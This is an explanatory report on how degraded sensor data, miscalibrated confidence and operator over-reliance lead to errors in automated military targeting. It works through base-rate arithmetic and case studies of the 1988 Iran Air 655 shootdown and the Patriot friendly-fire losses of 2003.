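# Bad sensor data and operator over-reliance in AI-enabled military targeting

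## How sensor data becomes a target recommendation, and where errors enter

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, check that they are allowed to attack it, and assign a weapon. Most of the work is sorting information, and satellites, drones, radars and intercepted calls now produce more of it than analysts can read. A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends an action, which a person may accept or reject. The first such systems, in the 1970s, ran on decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from large bodies of data, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). They pick out vehicles in video, parse intercepted messages, and combine the results into a single picture of the battlefield.

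These systems are attractive because they are fast. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used one such system, Maven Smart System, and twenty people to roughly match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Twenty people cannot look at as much of the underlying evidence as two thousand could, so more depends on what the software shows them.

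Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes the two by how their errors cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The distinction can blur in practice. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode in which the operator fires and an automatic mode in which the system fires.

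Policy relies heavily on that human step. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision-support systems. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that these systems leave human judgment intact. Whether they do depends on what the person at the end of the process can find out.

### From sensor to approval

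The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Staff usually start work on planned targets three or four days ahead, but they may have only minutes for a target that appears during the day's operations. According to the doctrine, a shorter cycle brings more risk because people have less time to coordinate. This section follows the data rather than these six steps, because errors are passed along with the data.

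A sensor records energy that reaches it, such as sunlight off a roof, heat from an engine, a radar echo or a phone's radio signal. Weather and smoke degrade that energy on the way. *Avoiding Fratricide* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a study of how forces come to fire on their own side, describes a trade-off between getting through smoke or rain and producing a detailed image. Radiation passes most easily through particles smaller than its wavelength, so infrared works in smoke that blocks visible light, and radar works in rain that blocks infrared. But a longer wavelength gives a coarser image unless the antenna grows in proportion. As a result, the sensor that still works in bad weather is often the one least able to distinguish a launcher from a truck.

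**Detection.** Software or a person then decides whether a reading is an object, and what kind. *Avoiding Fratricide* breaks this into a series of questions. Is the warm blob a rock or a vehicle? Does it have wheels or tracks? Is it a tank or a personnel carrier? Is it American or foreign, and if foreign, does it belong to an ally? Each question takes more detail to answer than the one before, so a hazy image may settle the early ones but not the last. A detector can report a target that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a miss).

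Machine-learning detectors also tend to fail when the images they process in use look different from the ones they were trained on, a problem known as distribution shift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work on a German or Russian town. According to the paper, operators do not always notice the drop in performance.

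A track is the system's running record of one detected object, with its estimated position, speed and identity. Tracks usually go wrong because data is missing, for example when a launcher drives into a tunnel or the drone watching it turns away for a minute. Under Air Force doctrine, staff who lose continuity go back to fixing the target's position, and may have to find it again from scratch. If software instead joins the old track to the next vehicle out of the tunnel, it can identify a civilian van as the launcher. Later readings of the van will be accurate but won't correct its identity.

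Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors or databases into one estimate, such as an object's identity. For aircraft, an important input is identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded query to an aircraft or vehicle and reads any reply. A valid reply is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the aircraft may be neutral, or may be a friend whose transponder, the device that answers the query, has failed. Other clues can also become unreliable. During the Cold War, NATO forces could tell friend from enemy by the make of the equipment. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used the same Soviet tanks as Syria and the same French aircraft as France, both of which fought on the American side.

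Fusion helps most when the sources can fail separately. Probasco and colleagues warn that a platform can flood the data stream with one sensor's reports from one area, leading both people and computers to give that sensor too much weight. An enemy can also spoof a sensor by feeding it a false signal, which can then become part of the fused picture.

Rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire, include an assumption about objects that nobody can identify, and this assumption varies. During hostilities, an aircraft approaching a US carrier must show that it is friendly or at least harmless, because one attacker that gets through may disable the ship. Fighters defending a wide area with several layers of defence behind them treat an unknown aircraft as a possible friend until positive evidence shows otherwise. The same missing identification friend or foe (IFF) reply leads to different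 recommendations because the consequences of shooting a friend or sparing an enemy differ between the two situations.

Blanchard and Bruun write that a decision-support system may use the picture it has built to describe what is relevant, predict what will happen or recommend an action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate recommendation with an example in which analysts ask a system for targets in an area. The system combines intercepted calls between commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by people nearby, and returns a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions.

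At this stage, the target list depends as much on records, such as what a building is used for or who owns a phone, as on live sensors. Records become stale when they were once correct but no longer describe the world. Stale data is central to the dispute over the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. These errors are hard to spot because the record may have passed every check when it was created. Unless the system stores and displays the date of the last check, operators can't distinguish a ten-year-old entry from one made yesterday.

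**Approval.** Before an attack, US staff are supposed to confirm that the target's location is accurate, that it is not on the no-strike list, and that the attack complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They also estimate the damage to civilians. This work takes time and requires evidence the staff can examine.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and the AI Now Institute, follows an analyst through an invented case. A phone enters a watched area and sends a text. Software translates it as "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Registration data links the phone to a man named Christo. An algorithm has scored his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which is the threshold. The analyst has three minutes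 to review his posts, contacts and movements, skips part of the evidence, and confirms the score. Everything the analyst knows about the case comes from the same software. Airwars is a critic of these systems and wrote the story to make a point, so it does not show how often this happens, but it is a convincing account of how it could.

This problem is older than AI. An artillery battery that fires on a forward observer's report cannot independently confirm what the observer saw.

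### Wrong answers and wrong confidence

A system may produce a wrong output, such as labeling a truck as a launcher. It may also state the wrong confidence level, such as 90% for a kind of label that is right half the time. That confidence level is wrong even when the label is correct. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence should be right. A well-calibrated system still makes mistakes, but its users know roughly how many to expect and can decide how much checking a strike needs.

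The wording of a prediction also affects how well a reader can judge it. Probasco and colleagues contrast a screen that displays a 90% chance of an uprising with one that displays that unrest followed in 90% of past cases where certain indicators appeared. The number is the same, but the second version shows where it came from, so the reader has some chance of noticing that today's case is unlike the past ones.

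An invented example shows how much the results can change when sensor data gets worse. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through a district and 100 of them are missile launchers. In clear air, a detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. In haze, it finds 70% and wrongly flags 5%. A human reviewer then checks each alert and approves all the true ones and one in five of the false ones.

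| | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts (from 100 launchers) | 95 | 70 |
| False alerts (from 9,900 other vehicles) | 99 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 49% | 12% |
| False alerts the reviewer approves | about 20 | 99 |
| Share of approved alerts that are correct | 83% | 41% |

Most people who hear "finds 95%, wrongly flags 1%" would expect nearly every alert to be right. About half are. The reason is that other vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to one, so a small error rate among them produces as many alerts as a high success rate among launchers. Bayes' rule states the general relation. The probability that an alert is a launcher equals the probability of a true alert divided by the probability of any alert, true or false:

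P(launcher given alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.49

In the haze, the same calculation gives (0.70 × 0.01) ÷ (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or 0.12. Most of the fall comes from the false-alarm rate, which rises by only four percentage points but applies to 9,900 vehicles. The drop in the detection rate from 95% to 70% accounts for little of it.

Now suppose the screen shows 49% beside every alert because engineers measured that figure in clear air. The figure is perfectly calibrated for those conditions, even though about half the alerts are wrong. In haze, the screen still shows 49%, which overstates the chance of a launcher about fourfold. A system that measured the haze could lower the number or abstain, meaning it would withhold an answer.

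The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how rare the targets are. If operators move the detector to a district with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, about 9% of its alerts will be correct, even in clear air and with the sensor and software working exactly as before. Because targets are rarer there, a confidence figure from the old district does not apply.

### Why the reviewer may add little

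According to the table, the reviewer removes four out of five false alerts. In haze, 99 false alerts still get through, as many as the detector would produce in clear air without a reviewer, and 25 more launchers escape.

Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the reviewer is as accurate in haze as in clear air. The detector flagged the extra vehicles because haze blurred them into the shape of a launcher, and they will probably look like launchers to a reviewer who sees the same image. If the reviewer accepts four in five false alerts instead of one in five, 396 get through. Only 15% of approved alerts are then correct, barely better than the 12% with no review or with a reviewer who approves everything.

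How much a second sensor helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If two sensors with the haze figures make independent errors, and the system raises an alert only when both flag a vehicle, they produce 49 true alerts and about 25 false ones. That makes 66% of alerts correct, but the system misses half the launchers. If the second feed is a copy of the first, only 12% of alerts are correct, the same as with one sensor, even though the display shows two sources in agreement.

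*Avoiding Fratricide* attributes most friendly-fire deaths to a chain of errors and argues that breaking any one link would prevent them. In one computer simulation of land combat, such deaths vanished when forces had either perfect knowledge of where everyone was or perfect identification friend or foe (IFF). Each remedy works by giving the shooter correct information they lacked. A reviewer can do the same by sending a drone below the haze or calling a unit on the ground, but rereading the screen does not supply the missing information.

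Errors depend on the time available to identify a target as well as on the data. In US Army training exercises, friendly-fire mistakes became less common as the range shortened and targets became easier to recognise. They rose sharply again at very short range, where crews had a better view but little time to use it.

### Operator bias and orders to trust the system

Real operators adjust to the software, sometimes badly, whereas the table assumed a fixed rate for the reviewer. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and experimenters have measured it in pilots and military cadets. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the reviewer approves a fuel truck as a target because the screen flagged it. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert.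 In the haze, 30 launchers trigger no alert, and an operator who has stopped watching the road will miss one in plain view.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which an operator rejects automated advice that would have improved the decision. An operator who has seen 495 false alerts may start to dismiss every alert. That suspicion is reasonable while the haze lasts, but it becomes aversion if it continues after the air clears and half the alerts are real. Whether an operator trusts a system too much or too little depends on how accurate the system is at that moment, and operators can't judge that from a badly calibrated display.

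Operators sometimes accept recommendations because they were ordered to, which can look like bias. Kahn and colleagues treat over-reliance as human error except where procedures instruct operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. Suppose a commander orders the reviewer to approve anything above 40%. If every alert shows 49%, the reviewer must approve all 495 false ones, whatever they think of the software. Probasco and colleagues describe a milder form of this pressure, in which an organisation sees that the software is fast and cuts the staff or the time for each decision.

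Anyone investigating a bad strike needs to distinguish an operator's habit of deference from an order or a quota, because better training may fix the habit but won't change the order or quota. The difference can be hard to see from outside. Airwars writes that the three-minute limit in its story raises the risk of automation bias. That is probably right, but even a very sceptical analyst would have been under the same limit.

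## Iran Air Flight 655: correct data misread by the crew in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar had tracked the airliner accurately since take-off, but members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards the ship. O'Connor (2026) points out in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the ship had no AI aboard. Writers on military AI still cite the case, but draw opposite lessons from it.

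Most of this section comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added comments, and they disagree on some important points.

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers that track many ships and aircraft at once and control the ship's missiles. The crew read its output on consoles and four large screens. According to Crowe, the Navy had never claimed that Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Operators could not tell from the radar how big an aircraft was.

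### The seven minutes

*Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. The airfield was both military and civilian, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship's radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, which listed Flight 655 for 06:20. The ship began sending radio warnings at 06:49 but received no answer.

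At about 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and a colleague tagged the track "F-14" on a large screen. Around the same time, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

A minute later *Vincennes* told the task force commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification. One officer on *Vincennes*, who had seen the altitude slowly rising, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

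Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Somewhere inside 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was losing altitude. According to Crowe, the order to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The airliner was still climbing when two missiles hit it eight miles from the ship.

| Distance from ship | What Aegis recorded | What crew members later recalled |
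|---|---|---|
| 34 miles | 6,160 feet, civilian-type code only | A military code, possible F-14 |
| 20 miles | 10,000 feet, climbing | Altitude starting to fall |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet; 10,000 feet and falling |

The right-hand column comes from memory, and Fogarty had to estimate some of the times. His analysts also could not recover what Rogers and his closest advisers had called up on their consoles.

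Some of the crew read the data correctly. In several radio warnings, operators on *Vincennes* accurately gave the climbing aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. They addressed some of these warnings to an "Iranian fighter".

### A military code from somewhere else

Only military aircraft use Mode II of identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, while any aircraft can use Mode III. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760, as the control tower had instructed, and Aegis recorded no other IFF signal from it. The identification supervisor saw Mode II code 1100 on a separate indicator.

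Fogarty's explanation depends on how that indicator worked. When an operator selected a track, the equipment listened for replies from a window around the track's position at that moment. The window stayed there until the operator moved it by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had moved towards the ship, but the window was still near the airfield, where a parked military aircraft could have replied. A layer of air over the sea was trapping radio signals that day and carrying them further than usual, so a reply could have reached the ship.

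Crist found this plausible but wrote that nobody could verify where the signal came from. It almost certainly did not come from Flight 655, because Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II. If Fogarty is right, the supervisor attached a real signal to the wrong track. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but the "F-14" label remained.

### The track number and the altitude

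Ships that share a radar picture identify each aircraft by a track number. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, and the number later changed to 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got data for something 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Anyone still using the old number would have been reading another aircraft's data.

Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the track number 4131, but somebody may still have looked up 4474 by mistake. Crew members remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, although Aegis never recorded it above 385 before the missiles hit. This discrepancy is weak evidence of such a mistake, and the record does not show that the men who reported a descent had used 4474.

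The altitude display was a more definite problem. The large screens, where Rogers was following the gunboats, could not show altitude in real time. A console could, but only as a number in a small block of text alongside course, speed, range and several other items. The console did not indicate whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare.

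Fogarty suggests that the tactical information coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. This is quite believable because the two numbers were similar: as the range fell from 15 to 10 miles, the altitude rose from 11,000 to 13,000 feet. Crist writes that the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate produced by reading miles as thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

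The mix-up doesn't explain every wrong altitude. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the falling aircraft passed through that height.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The claim seems to come from their 2024 paper, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which cites a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings* for it.

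According to the Navy's investigation, Aegis recorded the correct position, speed, altitude and transponder code for Flight 655 but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. People labeled the track, first as "unknown-assumed enemy" and then as "F-14". The Mode III transponder code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use Mode III and fly along commercial air routes.

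"Rejected" also misdescribes most of what happened. Rogers normally relied on his officers instead of his own console readout. His air-warfare adviser had a readout directly in front of him but, according to Crist, did not check the descent reports against it. The 2024 paper is more accurate in saying that the crew did not seem to recognise the information.

Kania (2018) writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much. This is wrong about Aegis as a whole, but it fits the IFF indicator fairly well. The crew believed a misleading reading from that indicator and missed several accurate readings from their equipment.

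It is unclear whether reading the data correctly would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what Aegis recorded. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe disagreed with both. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been unidentified and assumed hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He added that an attacker could send a civilian code, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack.

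Crowe is right that the starting assumption put the burden of proof on the airliner, but he plays down the altitude too much. Fogarty calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, and Rogers himself listed the reported descent among his reasons for firing.

### Stress, expectation and command

Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a particular event unconsciously bend new information to fit it. The crew had plenty of reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS *Stark* the year before, Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with US ships in April, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Once the coordinator believed he was tracking an F-14, he would expect to see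 it descend.

The crew of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and read a civilian-type code and a rising altitude. Some of them took it for a commercial flight, and their captain judged it no threat even though *Vincennes* had called it an F-14. This fits the stress explanation, but the comparison is rough because *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

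Stress also doesn't explain why one petty officer's mistake went unchecked. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and also assigned him to talk to the task force commander by radio. A less experienced officer, not yet fully qualified, took over the ship's air-warfare post. The coordinator thought this officer weak and began to take the lead himself. Three other crew members backed the report of a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had done so independently, so their agreement may have added little evidence. A 1992 thesis in *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, The Black Vault's collection of declassified files, also looks to organisation and context for an explanation, whereas other studies had concentrated on stress.

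The crew also read too much into the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings. The fact-checking site Snopes notes that *Vincennes* called on distress frequencies rather than the air traffic control frequencies, where an airline pilot was most likely to answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off to monitor the civilian distress channel. Even if he heard a warning to an "Iranian F-14", he would have had little reason to think it was for him.

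Earlier command decisions had left the crew with very little time. According to *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), by the American diplomatic history association ADST, *Vincennes* had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters. That put the ship in a battle close to a busy airport and under a commercial air route. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Crowe put the main blame on Iran, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it.

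Iran denies that there was a misidentification. *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), Iran's submission to the International Court of Justice, calls the shootdown an international crime. It argues that *Vincennes* had the flight schedule, that Flight 655 was the only airliner due to cross the Gulf from Bandar Abbas early that morning, and that it was still within its scheduled flying time. This is good evidence that the crew should have taken the possibility of an airliner more seriously, but weaker evidence that they knew it was one, since *Vincennes* was still reporting at 07:19, 25 minutes after firing, that it had shot down an F-14.

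Iran also objects that the Pentagon published its report with hundreds of deletions, and that the international civil aviation inquiry relied heavily on that report. The complaint is fair, and this account relies heavily on the report too. But the tapes did not help the Navy's case. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

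### What the Navy changed, and whether more trust would have helped

When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis. However, the recommendations also covered the equipment. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the IFF window follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. For training, Fogarty proposed missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners and send civilian codes.

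Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The announcement does not establish which changes reached ships. The Navy later studied the incident in a research program on tactical decisions under stress. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that this work pointed to the design of the Aegis interface and to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief. Nobody faced discipline. Crist had sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

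More trust in the altitude readout would probably have helped. If the adviser had looked at his console and believed it over the shouting, he could have told Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. But an order to trust the system would also have applied to the IFF indicator and the "F-14" tag on the large screen, which were both wrong. The crew needed to notice that their sources disagreed and to know which was more reliable, and the displays did little to help them do either. In 2003, trust in the Patriot air-defence system was part of the problem when it misclassified friendly aircraft.

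The case is also a poor example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave Rogers no recommendation about what the aircraft was or whether to fire.

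## Air defences that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down another F/A-18 over the Red Sea, but both crew members ejected and survived. In these cases the equipment supplied a wrong label, a false track or no identification at all, whereas the crew of *Vincennes* had misread mostly accurate data. The automation in Patriot and in *Gettysburg*'s Aegis system largely followed rules that engineers had written by hand.

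### How Patriot classified tracks

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. Its computer compares each track's flight path and other features with stored criteria for different threats, including anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal and so endanger the battery itself. A missing reply to an IFF query counts towards a hostile classification, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry's findings.

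Operators see the classification as a symbol on a radar screen, and their options depend on the mode. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, considers automatic mode close to all-or-nothing because a crew that selects it has few ways to influence how the computer chooses and engages a target.

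The Army's contractor adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, Army guidance ruled out automatic mode. The guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army was nevertheless confident in automatic mode afterwards, and then reduced the experience and training of its crews.

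### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at almost 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

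The board blamed the classification on criteria that were too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, when the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. A Tornado descending towards its base matched them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

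Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed in both the aircraft and the air defence system. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and it passed, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The navigator checked the switches in flight, and they were set correctly. The RAF had procedures for an aircraft returning without IFF, but this crew had no reason to use them.

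The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though how much they mattered is unclear. Mode 1 would have helped only if the fault on the Tornado had left it working, and a general power failure might have disabled both modes.

The battery also had poor communications. Its equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. Without it, the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The board also suspected that the poor connection had made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain.

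The computer mislabelled a real aircraft, and nothing available to it or the crew showed that the transponder had failed. The crew could have waited or asked the other battery, but that is a lot to expect of people who believe a missile is a minute away, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Register (2004) quoted a description of them as "inexperienced US troops". The board called them fully trained, which is more worrying because it means the training itself needed to change.

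It is unclear how much of the decision to launch was the crew's. The board describes a crew that chose to launch, whereas Hawley traces both losses in 2003 to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The practical difference may have been small, since in Hawley's view an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode the crew selects.

The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both measures would give the aircrew a chance to find the fault, and they have more time to do so than the battery.

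### The F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before it fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Electromagnetic interference had caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile where there was none. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare, but the director's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The newest Patriot interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected position of its target. There was no missile for the seeker to find, but White's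 jet was nearby. The Register reports that two Patriots brought it down.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, describes the case differently. According to the public summary of its classified report, Patriot classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley's version is more detailed and explains how an interceptor meant for a ballistic missile could hit a jet. Neither account establishes whether White's IFF transponder was working. If Hawley is right, even a valid reply might not have helped, because it would have belonged to a different track from the one Patriot was attacking.

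The machine produced the false track, but the launch also required a human mistake about what the machine would do next. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Commanders had added a human step through the standby arrangement, which turned a routine preparatory order into an order to fire, but they had not made this effect obvious to the person giving the order.

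An Army board found that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and points out that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. That is a good argument against punishing one officer, but it does not refute the board's finding. If the evidence was there, an operator who knew how to look for it might have saved the aircraft.

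The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule largely ended Patriot's role in the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have caused.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

In 2003, Patriot did well at its main job, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas over 30 days. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

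Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But it made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them brought down friendly aircraft. As in the invented launcher example, real targets were rare, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Defense Science Board added that about 60 Patriot units were watching the same skies, which gave the system perhaps millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

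The board judged that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted protected corridors for returning aircraft, which would give a battery's crew some evidence of identity that did not depend on a transponder.

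The members criticised Mode 4 most harshly, saying it "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and they were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. They also said that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft lacked the links needed to share and match their tracks routinely, contrary to a common assumption, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". More operator control would help such a battery only if its operators had another source of information besides the Patriot screen.

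### Why it is hard to supervise a reliable system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the study that followed, begins his explanation with how automation changes the crews' job.

When a computer controls an engagement, the operator becomes a monitor. The operator has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, because an automated system has more parts. People find it tiring to stay alert when nothing unusual happens for hours, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem unnecessary. When something goes wrong, the operator has to work out what is happening before deciding whether to intervene, which takes longer than it would for someone who had been in control all along.

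Operators also lose skill over months and years when they rarely run engagements by hand, and the difficult cases that the software cannot handle need the most practice. Hawley therefore rejects the idea that automation lets an army manage with less expert crews. To overrule the computer sensibly, an operator has to understand both how it reaches its classifications and how to do the job without it.

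This account only partly fits the losses of 2003. The crew that shot down the Tornado were paying attention. They noticed the symbol, sent an IFF query and followed their rules, but they wrongly trusted the system and had too little practice with false alarms. The order to bring the launchers to ready is a better example of an operator losing track of what an automated system was doing.

Hawley also had a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls one of the Army's investigators saying that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Two incidents are too few to prove his theory of attention, but he has stronger evidence from later tests of software upgrades. Patriot crews kept making similar mistakes in those tests, especially when events departed from the script.

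Hawley recommended hands-on training with "tough cases", so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. The Army's own board had criticised the existing courses for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. Simulators can help, but Hawley cautions that it is hard to recreate the extreme situations where a crew's intervention matters most.

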